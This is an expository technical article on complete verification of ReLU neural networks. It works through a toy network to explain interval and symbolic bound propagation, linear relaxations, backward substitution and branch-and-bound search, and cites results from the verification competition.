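# Complete neural network verification and its limits for learned safety components

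## What a verifier is asked and what its answer means

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to check how a trained neural network behaves. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. The idea comes from software engineering, where engineers already use such proofs to check security protocols and hardware. Networks are harder to verify because no programmer wrote down the rule a network follows, so the proof has to work from a large table of numbers. Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools in the latest round.

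One query is small enough to settle by hand. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

$$z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + 3z_2), \quad z_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1 + 2z_2)$$

$$y_1 = z_3, \quad y_2 = -2z_3 - z_4$$

Let each input take any value from −1 to 1. Does $y_1$ stay below 7 for every such pair?

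### The network, the box and the condition

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the function max(0, z), which returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. A feed-forward ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU, although the output layer usually omits the ReLU. Training sets the weights and constants (together called "weights" from here on), and verification starts after they are fixed.

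Much of the literature never defines the verification problem explicitly. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021), in *DEEPSPLIT*, do, and their definition fits most of the field. A problem consists of a ReLU network $f$, an input constraint and an output constraint. The input constraint gives each input $x_k$ a lower limit $l_k$ and an upper limit $u_k$, so the allowed inputs form a box. The output constraint has the form

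$$\bigwedge_i \Big( \bigvee_j \; a_{i,j}^\top f(x) + b_{i,j} < 0 \Big)$$

which is a list of clauses that must all hold, where a clause holds as soon as one of its linear inequalities does. The network is safe if every input in the box leads to an output that satisfies the constraint. Otherwise it is unsafe, and any input in the box whose output breaks the constraint is a counterexample. The input set and the output condition together make up the specification.

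The toy query needs only one inequality, $y_1 - 7 < 0$. Practical specifications use both the "and" and the "or". To require that a classifier give class $c$ the highest score, a specification joins the inequalities $y_j - y_c < 0$ for every other class $j$ with "and". Some aircraft collision-avoidance networks issue the advice with the lowest score, and engineers may want a proof that such a network never issues a particular piece of advice in a given situation. At least one other score must then be lower than the score for that advice, so the specification joins the inequalities with "or".

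The correct answer can depend on whether the condition uses a strict inequality. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores of two classes, and the condition is that class 1 wins throughout the box, $y_2 - y_1 < 0$. The difference $y_1 - y_2$ equals $3z_3 + z_4$, which is never negative, so class 1 never loses. But wherever $x_1 \le -|x_2|$, a quarter of the box, all four ReLUs return zero and the scores tie. A tie violates the strict inequality, so the correct answer is "unsafe". If the condition were $y_2 - y_1 \le 0$, the correct answer would be "safe".

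The most common specification is local robustness, which requires the predicted class to stay the same throughout a small set around one example. If the set contains every input that differs from the example $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each coordinate, it is a box with limits $x_k - \epsilon$ and $x_k + \epsilon$ in coordinate $k$. For an image, every pixel may then become slightly lighter or darker, independently of the others. A counterexample is an input in the set with a different predicted class, also called an adversarial example. Each example needs its own query, so 200 test images require 200 queries, and proofs for all of them still don't cover inputs outside those boxes.

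*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard query language a formal meaning, under which the verifier must determine whether any input satisfies all the listed assertions. In the competition's files, these assertions describe a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" is the desired answer because it means no counterexample exists, while "satisfiable" comes with an input that breaks the condition. The older version of the language could describe only one pass through one network, so it could not express, for instance, that raising an input never lowers the output. That statement compares two inputs and so needs two copies of the network, which the new version allows.

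### How finitely many cases cover infinitely many inputs

The box in the toy query holds infinitely many points. A proof is still possible because a ReLU network is linear in pieces. Whether $z_1$ is on depends only on the sign of $x_1 + x_2$, and whether $z_2$ is on depends only on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. The two diagonals of the box therefore cut it into four triangles, and on each of them $y_1$ follows one linear formula:

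- right triangle: $4x_1 - 2x_2$
- top triangle: $x_1 + x_2$
- bottom triangle: $3x_1 - 3x_2$
- left triangle: $0$

A linear formula on a triangle takes its largest value at a corner. The corners of these triangles are the centre of the box and the box's own four corners. The value of $y_1$ is 2 at (1, 1), 6 at (1, −1), and 0 at the centre and the other two corners. So $y_1$ never exceeds 6, and the network is safe for the condition $y_1 < 7$.

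That proof required running the network on only five inputs. A tester who ran the same five would get the same outputs but learn nothing about the points in between. The proof covers those points because it also uses the fact that the network is linear within each triangle.

Developers have traditionally validated networks by running them on a large collection of inputs and checking the outputs, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. The set of possible inputs is effectively infinite, so no collection can cover it. Even for a network with five input variables, testing every combination of 100 values for each takes ten billion runs and leaves gaps between the tested points. A better search makes counterexamples easier to find but cannot show that there are none. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples points, searches from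 the promising ones for the output's minimum and maximum, and reports a condition as proved if the range it has found excludes a violation. Its own description calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound. The competition also includes SoundnessBench, a set of problems with deliberately planted counterexamples that the standard gradient-based search has trouble finding.

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) define an activation pattern as a record of which units are on for a given input, and an activation region as the set of all inputs that share a pattern. Within a region, each ReLU either always passes its value on or always returns zero, so the whole network computes a single linear formula. The toy network's second output also bends along the line $x_2 = x_1/3$, which splits the right triangle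 in two. The network therefore has five regions, although its four units have 16 conceivable on-off patterns.

A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns. Because that number is finite, a method that always reaches an answer can exist, but checking the regions one at a time is impractical for most networks. The collision networks in the competition have 300 units each, which allows up to $2^{300}$ patterns, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Far fewer occur in practice, but Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, note that the number of regions grows exponentially with the input dimension and the size of the network. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even counting the regions exactly is computationally hard (#P-hard) for networks with a single hidden layer, and that with two hidden layers it is NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one region.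 A usable verifier therefore has to settle large parts of the box at once, without listing the regions inside.

### Safe, unsafe and unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Safe" means it has found a proof. "Unsafe" should come with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it once. "Unknown" means the verifier reached no conclusion.

The toy network shows how an "unknown" arises. Over the box, $z_1$ and $z_2$ can each reach 2, so a verifier that bounds each unit separately gets an upper bound of 8 for $y_1 = z_1 + 3z_2$. This bound is too high to prove $y_1 < 7$, but it doesn't refute it either, because no input produces 8. $z_1$ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and $z_2$ only at (1, −1). A verifier that stops here can only report "unknown", and reporting "unsafe" because of this bound would be wrong.

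A verifier is sound if it never reports "safe" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct "safe" or "unsafe". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Incomplete methods leave some problems undecided in exchange for speed, and they can be very useful when they succeed. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that their algorithm is both sound and complete. It loses no counterexamples, and in the worst case it ends once it has split the problem on every ReLU.

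A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach a verdict only if it has enough time. The first researchers to attempt the queries about the collision networks needed anything from seconds to days, and some of their runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, each of these queries had 116 seconds. A complete verifier that hits its time limit returns no verdict, which for the user is the same as an "unknown" from an incomplete one.

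The theorems also cover only the algorithm, and a program that implements it can give wrong answers because of bugs or rounding errors. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150. Ladner and colleagues still record at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. Some of the eight are unfinished prototypes. One of these, Agate, accounts for 955 cases, and its developer reports a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The eight also include the overall winner, which had one case.

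### What the guarantee covers

All this effort makes most sense where a wrong output can do harm. A learned safety component is a trained network on whose output the safety of a larger system depends. The competition's problems include three examples:

- A collision advisor takes five numbers that describe an encounter between two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of turning advice.
- A controller certificate is a network that marks a set of states of a physical system as safe, on the claim that the controller will never steer the system out of that set.
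- A sentence filter takes a list of 30 numbers that encodes a sentence and sorts it into one of two classes, so that it can screen what reaches a larger language system.

The advisor's input sets are boxes that cover part of the space of possible encounters. The certificate's input set is the entire bounded state space, because one bad state anywhere would invalidate the claim. Each of the filter's input sets is a small box around the encoded variants of one known sentence.

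Every guarantee has the same form: for the network with exactly these weights, every input in this set gives an output that meets this condition. It covers only those weights, that input set and that condition. In the toy network, $y_1$ is proved to stay below 7 inside the box, but at (1.3, −1), just outside it, $y_1$ is 7.2. The bound can also fail inside the box if the weights change. If further training raises the weight 3 in the formula for $z_3$ to 3.6, $y_1$ is 7.2 at the corner (1, −1). The old proof is still correct for the old weights, but the retrained network needs its own proof.

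The proof does not show that the condition was the right one to check. If outputs become dangerous at $y_1 = 5$, a proof that $y_1 < 7$ can be correct without ruling out dangerous outputs. The proof also covers only inputs in the specified set, so an engineer who wants to rely on it in service must know by some other means that the inputs will stay inside that set.

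## Bounding a network's output by symbolic interval propagation

Bounding each unit of the toy network separately gave an upper limit of 8 for an output that never exceeds 6. This limit was correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 7. Symbolic interval propagation (SIP) finds tighter limits by carrying linear functions of the inputs through the layers instead of plain numbers. Its versions differ mainly in how they treat a ReLU that is on for some allowed inputs and off for others.

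Two units are enough to compare them. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over [−1, 1] again, and let

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$$

These are the toy network's first two units with their outputs added. From here on, $z$ is the input to a ReLU and $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is its output. The true maximum of $y$ is 2. When both units are on, $y$ is $2x_1$. When only one is on, $y$ is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, and when both are off, $y$ is 0. None of these can exceed 2 in the box, and $y$ equals 2 all along the edge $x_1 = 1$.

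### Why plain intervals are loose

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a range and computes on the endpoints:

$$[l, u] + [l', u'] = [l + l',\; u + u'], \qquad [l, u] - [l', u'] = [l - u',\; u - l']$$

A positive weight multiplies both ends of a range, and a negative weight also swaps them. A ReLU turns $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$. The final range contains every output the network can produce.

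In the example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie in [−2, 2], so $a_1$ and $a_2$ lie in [0, 2] and $y$ lies in [0, 4]. The upper limit is twice the true maximum. No input reaches this limit, as with the toy network's limit of 8, because $x_2$ would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The limit is loose because the ranges do not include the fact that the two units share their inputs.

This is the dependency problem, which Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) illustrate in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* by subtracting a range from itself. For $x$ in $[l, u]$, $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives $[l - u, u - l]$ because it treats the two copies of $x$ as varying independently. The problem is severe in networks because each layer's ranges are used to compute the next layer's.

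Interval arithmetic can lose enough precision to make a proof fail. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a made-up network that computes a drone's steering angle from the distance $d$ to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's approach angle $\theta$, between 1 and 5. One hidden unit computes $2d + 3\theta$, another computes $d + \theta$, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the steering angle stays below 20. Both units are always on, so the output is exactly $d + 2\theta$, and its true range is [6, 16].

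### Carrying formulas instead of numbers

ReluVal, the verifier that Wang and colleagues built on this observation, keeps two linear formulas in the network's inputs for each unit. One formula, $L$, never exceeds the unit's value, and the other, $U$, never falls below it. In the first layer, the two are the same. For later layers, let $W^+$ hold the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, and let $b$ be the constants. The formulas for the values entering the next layer are then

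$$U' = W^+ U + W^- L + b, \qquad L' = W^+ L + W^- U + b$$

A negative weight uses the opposite formula because subtracting a smaller number gives a larger result.

A linear formula on a box takes its maximum at a corner, so the maximum is easy to compute. At that corner, each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit, and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. Each input appears only once in the formula, so unlike $x_2$ above, it cannot take both limits at once.

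If a unit's computed lower bound is at least zero, the ReLU passes both formulas on unchanged. If the computed upper bound is at most zero, both formulas become zero. Neither step loses precision. No single linear formula describes the output of an unstable unit, whose computed lower bound is negative and upper bound is positive. For these units, ReluVal sets the lower formula to zero. It keeps the upper formula if that formula is never negative in the box, and otherwise replaces it with its largest value, a constant. Wang and colleagues call this step concretisation. They prove that the resulting range contains the true range and lies within the range from interval arithmetic. In their evaluation, the symbolic formulas removed 85.67% of the error in the output bounds.

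Symbolic interval propagation does not tighten the upper bound on $y$ in the two-unit example. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ run from −2 to 2, so both units are unstable. ReluVal therefore replaces each with the range [0, 2], and the upper bound on $y$ is again 4.

### Enclosing an unstable ReLU between two lines

The same group's next verifier, Neurify, keeps a formula even at an unstable unit. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose the ReLU between two straight lines, a construction known as a linear relaxation. Let $z_l < 0 < z_u$ be the computed bounds on the unit's input. The upper line is

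$$r_u(z) = \frac{z_u}{z_u - z_l}\,(z - z_l)$$

It joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range, from the point $(z_l, 0)$ to the point $(z_u, z_u)$. The graph is flat and then rises, so it never goes above the line between its ends. Neurify's lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin:

$$r_l(z) = \frac{z_u}{z_u - z_l}\, z$$

Its slope is between 0 and 1. For positive $z$ the line therefore stays below $z$, and for negative $z$ it stays below 0.

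In the example, $z_l = -2$ and $z_u = 2$, so the slope is ½ and the lines are $\tfrac12 z$ and $\tfrac12 z + 1$. Adding the two units gives

$$\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) \;\le\; y \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which leaves $x_1 \le y \le x_1 + 2$. The upper bound on $y$ is now 3.

Each line is furthest from the ReLU by

$$e = \frac{-z_l z_u}{z_u - z_l}$$

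The upper line is farthest from the ReLU at $z = 0$, and the lower line is farthest at both ends of the range. The distance is $e$ in each case, and Wang and colleagues prove that no other straight upper or lower bound has a smaller worst-case distance. Concretisation can overshoot by $z_u$, which is always more than $e$, though the difference depends on the unit. The relaxation reduces the overshoot from 2 to about 0.095 for an input between −0.1 and 2, but only from 0.1 to about 0.095 for an input between −2 and 0.1. Wang and colleagues report that the new relaxation cut, on average, 59.64% more of the overestimation error than ReluVal's method.

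The improvement does not always tighten both ends of a range. The formula $x_1$ gives $y$ a lower bound of −1, which is looser than ReluVal's bound of 0, even though $y$ is a sum of two ReLUs and so is never negative. Neurify's range of [−1, 3] is as wide as ReluVal's [0, 4].

### One formula per unit and a matrix of errors

Separate upper and lower formulas stop an *input* from taking two values at once, but a hidden unit can still do so. Suppose the example network has another output, $r = a_1$, and we want to prove that $r$ never exceeds $y$. This holds because $y = a_1 + a_2$ and $a_2$ is never negative. With Neurify's formulas, $r$ is at most $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1$ and $y$ is at least $x_1$, so the bound on $r - y$ is $\tfrac12(x_2 - x_1) + 1$, which can be as high as 2. The proof fails because the calculation places $a_1$ on its upper line in $r$ and on its lower line in $y$. A verifier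 could avoid this by merging the subtraction into the output layer's weights, but not if $r$ and $y$ had to pass through more ReLUs before the subtraction. Kern and colleagues trace such a conflict through a deeper network.

Error-based symbolic interval propagation (ESIP) keeps track of which unit each error came from. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, give a full account of it and note that the latest version of Neurify uses it. The method relies on Neurify's two lines being parallel, so that the vertical gap between them is $e$ everywhere. For every input in the box, the output of an unstable unit is therefore

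$$a = \frac{z_u}{z_u - z_l}\, z + t\,e \quad \text{for some } t \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The unit is on its lower line when $t = 0$ and on its upper line when $t = 1$. The method carries the lower line's formula forward and stores $e$ separately, with one column for each earlier unit.

For layer $i$, let $q^i(x)$ be the list of formulas for the values entering its units, and let $E^i$ be the error matrix. Row $k$ belongs to unit $k$ of the layer, and column $h$ belongs to an earlier ReLU $h$. The entry $E^i_{k,h}$ is the amount by which the value entering unit $k$ would change if unit $h$ moved from its lower line to its upper line. The first layer has no errors. For each later layer, the calculation goes as follows:

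1. Bound the value entering each unit $k$:

$$z_{l,k} = \min_x q^i_k(x) + \sum_{h:\,E^i_{k,h} < 0} E^i_{k,h}, \qquad z_{u,k} = \max_x q^i_k(x) + \sum_{h:\,E^i_{k,h} > 0} E^i_{k,h}$$

2. Pass the unit's formula and its row of errors through the ReLU by multiplying both by the slope of the lower line. The slope is 1 if the unit is always on and 0 if it is always off.
3. Add a new column for each unit in the layer, which holds that unit's own error $e$. For a stable unit, $e$ is 0.
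4. Multiply by the next layer's weights and add its constants $b^{i+1}$:

$$q^{i+1} = W^{i+1} q^{i,\mathrm{out}} + b^{i+1}, \qquad E^{i+1} = W^{i+1} E^{i,\mathrm{out}}$$

Here "out" marks the formulas and errors after steps 2 and 3. At the output layer, step 1 gives the final bounds.

In the example, both units have slope ½ and an error of $-(-2)(2)/4 = 1$. The formula for $y$ is $\tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 = x_1$, and its row of errors is (1, 1). The largest value of $x_1$ is 1, so the upper bound is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The smallest value of $x_1$ is −1 and no error is negative, so the lower bound is −1.

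For $y$ alone, these bounds are the same as Neurify's, but they can be tighter when two quantities share a unit. The output $r$ has the formula $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)$ and the errors (1, 0). Subtracting $y$ from $r$ gives the formula $\tfrac12(x_2 - x_1)$ and the errors (0, −1). The error from $a_1$ cancels, so the bound on $r - y$ falls from 2 to 1. Henriksen and Lomuscio point out that the errors cancel only if the verifier subtracts them before adding them up.

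DeepZ, from a group at ETH Zurich, uses much the same method in different notation. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues write each unit's value as a central value plus multiples of shared noise terms that range from −1 to 1. They also prove that, among pairs of parallel lines enclosing an unstable ReLU, the pair with slope $z_u/(z_u - z_l)$ encloses the smallest area.

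Requiring the lines to be parallel can loosen the bounds. In the example, the line $r_l(z) = 0$ would be a better lower bound for both units because it would show that $y$ is never negative. But the gap between that line and the upper line grows to $z_u$ at the right-hand end, so a method that stores one constant error per unit would have to store $z_u$, which gives the plain range $[0, z_u]$ again.

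### Substituting backwards from the output

Backward substitution allows lines with different slopes. It works from the output towards the inputs, so it can choose each unit's line based on how that unit affects the quantity being bounded. Two well-known versions are CROWN and DeepPoly. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. Henriksen and Lomuscio call the approach reversed symbolic interval propagation (RSIP) in *DEEPSPLIT*.

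To find an upper bound, the method writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each ReLU with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each ReLU with a negative coefficient by its lower line. It then writes each $z$ as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, collects the terms, and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. For a lower bound, it swaps the two lines.

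Collecting terms at each step lets them cancel before the method chooses a line. In the example, $r - y$ becomes $a_1 - a_1 - a_2 = -a_2$. The coefficient of $a_2$ is negative, so the method uses the lower line for $a_2$. With the line $r_l(z) = 0$, this shows that $r - y$ is at most 0, which proves that $r$ never exceeds $y$.

Any lower line $r_l(z) = s z$ with a slope $s$ from 0 to 1 is valid. Both 0 and $z$ are lower bounds for a ReLU, and using the two together would enclose its graph in a triangle. Singh and colleagues decided against this in DeepPoly because the number of formulas could explode as the analysis moves through the layers. DeepPoly keeps just one of the two lines, whichever encloses the smaller area with the upper line. The areas are

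$$\tfrac12 z_u (z_u - z_l) \;\text{ for } r_l(z) = 0, \qquad \tfrac12 (-z_l)(z_u - z_l) \;\text{ for } r_l(z) = z$$

so the zero line wins when the range extends further to the negative side. CROWN uses the same rule. Zhang and colleagues compared this choice with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines, on two image classifiers with 1,024 units per layer. The distance within which they could prove that the predicted class stays the same grew by 19–21% for one classifier and 26% for the other, while the computation took roughly twice as long.

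A small area does not guarantee a good bound. In the example, $r_l(z) = 0$, $r_l(z) = z$ and Neurify's parallel line all give the same area but different lower bounds for $y$. DeepPoly breaks the tie in favour of $r_l(z) = 0$, which gives the exact lower bound of 0. CROWN uses $r_l(z) = z$, which gives $y \ge 2x_1$ and a lower bound of −2. Neurify's parallel line gives −1. The best slope depends on the quantity the verifier is bounding, and later verifiers search for it.

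Changing the lower lines cannot improve the *upper* bound on $y$, because both units have positive coefficients and the bound therefore uses only their upper lines. DeepPoly's published example begins with the same two units and also gets an upper bound of 3 for their sum.

The main drawback of working backwards is the running time. The lines for a unit depend on its bounds $z_l$ and $z_u$, so the method must first run a separate substitution for every hidden layer, all the way back to the inputs. The number of steps therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues put the running time of CROWN at $O(m^2 n^3)$ for $m$ layers of $n$ units. Kern and colleagues work on a compromise that needs only one forward pass and still allows lines with different slopes. It treats the outputs of some unstable units as extra inputs, so that each can take only one value at a time,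 although this also prevents some earlier terms from cancelling. DeepSplit runs both methods, first RSIP and then ESIP, and uses the tighter bounds at each unit, which is safe because the true value has to satisfy both sets of bounds.

### Why the bounds are sound and why they loosen with depth

The soundness argument goes layer by layer. Suppose the bounds on the values entering a layer are correct for every input in the box. The two lines then enclose each ReLU over its whole range, so the bounds on the values leaving the layer are correct too. Bounds stay correct through a weighted sum if negative weights use the opposite bound, and the corner rule finds the exact maximum or minimum of a linear formula on the box. The values entering the next layer therefore also have correct bounds. Each layer's $z_l$ and $z_u$ must be correct before its lines are built, because a line built from a wrong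 value might cut through the ReLU's graph and exclude real values.

In the error-based method, each input has some choice of $t$ values that makes the formula plus its errors exactly equal to the network's output. Letting every $t$ vary freely between 0 and 1 therefore covers every output that an input produces, though it may also include outputs that no input produces.

All the looseness in the bounds comes from unstable units. Wang and colleagues prove for Neurify that a network with no unstable units has no error at its output. A small enough input box can make every unit stable. If $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.2, both units in the example are always on, and SIP gives the exact answer $y = 2x_1$, with a range of [0.8, 1.2]. Interval arithmetic still gives [0.6, 1.4]. As the box grows, more units become unstable, and each adds its own error.

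Depth makes this worse in two ways. Later weights multiply the errors from earlier layers, and these factors compound over many layers. The errors also widen the computed ranges of later units, which increases the errors those units add and can make a stable unit look unstable.

Both effects appear in the full toy network. Its third unit receives $a_1 + 3a_2$, which is always between 0 and 6. The error-based method gives this sum the formula $2x_1 - x_2$ and the errors (1, 3), because the weight of 3 triples the second unit's error. The computed range is therefore [−3, 7]. The third unit is actually stable, but the method has to treat it as unstable because the computed range extends below 0. It multiplies the formula and the old errors by a slope of 0.7 and adds a new error of 2.1, which gives the output $y_1$ a range of [−2.1, 7].

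Backward substitution with the lower line $r_l(z) = 0$ avoids that extra error because it establishes that $a_1 + 3a_2$ is at least 0 and passes this expression on unchanged. But its upper bound on $y_1$ is also 7. The condition was $y_1 < 7$, so both methods return "unknown", and a complete verifier must then split the problem into cases.

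## Splitting the problem into cases until the answer is exact

When its bounds are too loose to settle a query, a complete verifier divides the query into cases and bounds each one separately. A case covers fewer inputs than the original query, so its bounds are usually tighter. The verifier drops a case once the bounds prove the condition for every input in it, and divides the case again if they don't. This is branch and bound, a standard technique in optimisation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed that several verifiers with quite different designs, including ReluVal, Neurify and the older Reluplex, are forms of branch and bound. They differ in how they compute bounds, how they divide a case and which case they take next.

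### How DeepSplit searches

DeepSplit, the verifier by Henriksen and Lomuscio that combines two kinds of symbolic interval propagation, keeps a queue of cases. The queue starts with a single case that covers the whole input box. DeepSplit then repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the queue and compute bounds for every linear expression in the output condition. Where the case fixes a unit as on or off, use the matching straight piece of the ReLU instead of the two enclosing lines.
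2. For each clause of the condition, run a linear program to find an input at which the bounds would allow the clause to fail. If no clause has such an input, the case is proved.
3. If the program finds an input, run the network on it. If the real output breaks the condition, return "unsafe" with this input as the counterexample.
4. Otherwise, start a gradient search from that input. Each step moves the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, puts it back in the box if it has left, and runs the network again.
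5. If the search finds nothing, choose an unstable unit and add two cases to the queue. In one, the unit's input $z$ is at most zero, and in the other it is at least zero.

If the queue runs empty, the answer is "safe".

A linear program is a set of linear inequalities, and a solver either finds values that satisfy all of them or shows that none exist. In step 2, the variables are the network's inputs and the $t$ values from the error-based method. Every counterexample satisfies the program, but the solver may also choose $t$ values that no input produces, so the input it returns is only a candidate counterexample.

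The gradient search comes from VeriNet, an earlier verifier by the same two researchers, Henriksen and Lomuscio. They report that it was about ten times faster than other complete methods on safe queries about MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and about a thousand times faster on unsafe ones. It found every counterexample in those tests in under a second, while comparable tools ran for an hour on several of the same queries without an answer.

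A tool that proves more queries safe can still find fewer counterexamples. In DeepSplit's tests on convolutional networks, a rival tool, ERAN, proved 251 queries safe, compared with 240 for DeepSplit, but ERAN found only three counterexamples, while DeepSplit found 42. ERAN ran without the gradient attack that its developers had added for the 2020 competition, which probably explains much of the gap in counterexamples.

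### A true claim and a false one

The two-unit example from the previous section illustrates the loop. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, the units receive $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and $y$ is the sum of the units' outputs. The claim to verify is that $y$ is below 2.5.

The first upper bound on $y$ is $x_1 + 2$, which can reach 3. In the error-based form, the linear program has to satisfy

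$$x_1 + t_1 + t_2 \ge 2.5$$

with both $t$ values between 0 and 1. The solver might return the input (1, 1) with $t_1 = t_2 = 1$. The real output there is 2, so this is not a counterexample, and the gradient search cannot help because $y$ never exceeds 2. DeepSplit has to split a unit, say the first:

- If $z_1 \le 0$, the first unit is off and $y$ is just the second unit's output, which is at most 2. This case is proved.
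- If $z_1 \ge 0$, the first unit passes on $x_1 + x_2$. The second is still unstable, with the upper line $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$. The bound on $y$ is $\tfrac32 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 1$, which is 3 at (1, 1), no better than before.

Splitting the second case on $z_2$ finishes the proof. If $z_2 \le 0$, then $y = x_1 + x_2$, and if $z_2 \ge 0$, then $y = 2x_1$, so $y$ cannot exceed 2 in either case. The verifier has bounded five cases, including the original query, and the three it did not split make up the proof.

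The claim that $y$ is below 1.9 is false, since $y$ is 2 wherever $x_1 = 1$. How quickly DeepSplit finds a counterexample depends on which candidate the solver returns. The program now allows any input with $x_1 \ge -0.1$. If the solver returns (1, 0), running the network once on that input refutes the claim. If it returns (0.5, 0), both units are on and $y$ rises twice as fast as $x_1$, so the gradient search soon reaches a violation. If it returns (−0.1, 0), both units are off, and $y$ and its gradient are both zero. The search cannot move, so DeepSplit splits a unit. In the case where both units are on, the program requires $2x_1 \ge 1.9$, and every solution is a real counterexample.

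### Why the search must end

Splitting a unit removes its error, because the ReLU is exactly 0 in one case and exactly $z$ in the other. Once every unit in a case is fixed, the formula gives the network's true output for every input in that case. Any solution to the linear program is then a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the case contains no counterexample.

DeepSplit splits each unit at most once along any sequence of cases, so a network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ fully split cases. The two halves of each split together contain every input in the original case, so splitting never loses a counterexample. DeepSplit therefore always reaches a correct "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, assuming exact arithmetic and enough time.

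This argument depends on enforcing the split constraints, the inequalities such as $z_1 \ge 0$ that define a case. Suppose the claim is that $y$ stays above −0.5. When both units are on, the formula is $y = 2x_1$, which falls to −2 at the edge of the box where $x_1 = -1$. But both units are off at that edge, so the formula does not apply there, and the real $y$ is never negative. The constraints $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ add up to $2x_1 \ge 0$, which proves the claim in this case. Without them, the verifier could neither prove the claim nor find a real counterexample, and it would have no unit left to split.

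For a unit in the first layer, the constraint is an exact inequality in the inputs, but the formula for a deeper unit carries errors from any earlier units that are still unstable. Neurify avoided these errors by splitting the first layer before the later ones. VeriNet could split in any order, but its constraints used a worst-case value for the errors. DeepSplit writes each constraint with the same $t$ variables that appear in the output bound, so a unit cannot be on its upper line in one inequality and on its lower line in another. Henriksen and Lomuscio compared worst-case and shared-variable constraints on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers. Both solved 75 queries, but the worst-case constraints took 185 seconds and an average of 82,966 cases, compared with 32 seconds and 8,643 cases for the shared variables.

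A fully split search is infeasible for any useful network. In practice, a complete verifier succeeds when its bounds settle most cases after a few splits, so the choice of split matters greatly.

### Splitting inputs or splitting units

Halving the range of one input is the simpler way to divide a query. Each half is an ordinary box, so there are no split constraints to enforce. The smaller range can tighten the bounds in every layer, whereas splitting a unit mainly tightens those in the layers after it.

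Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs. Bunel and colleagues tested both kinds of split on 188 queries about the collision networks, which have five inputs. Their best method halves the range of the input expected to improve the bound most, and it solved 98.4% of the queries within one hour per query. Reluplex, which splits units, solved 79.3% within two hours per query, although it used a slower solver for its linear programs. Much of the gain came from better bounds and a better choice of input. A version that halves the longest side of the box performed about as well as one that splits units in a fixed order.

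An MNIST image has 784 inputs. Halving one pixel's range barely changes the bounds, and halving every pixel's range once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes. The input-splitting method that did so well on the collision queries fell far behind on MNIST networks. A version that splits units instead, but recomputes every bound with linear programs, solved none of the easier queries within its 100-second limit because each case took too long. BaBSR, which did best, uses bounds that are quick to compute and scores the units to choose the next split.

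Which method works best depends on more than the number of inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built small artificial networks with 5 to 25 inputs, in which units in the same layer have nearly the same weights. Input splitting did worst on these, even though they have few inputs. A general-purpose optimisation solver did best when given the whole network, with one on-off variable for each ReLU.

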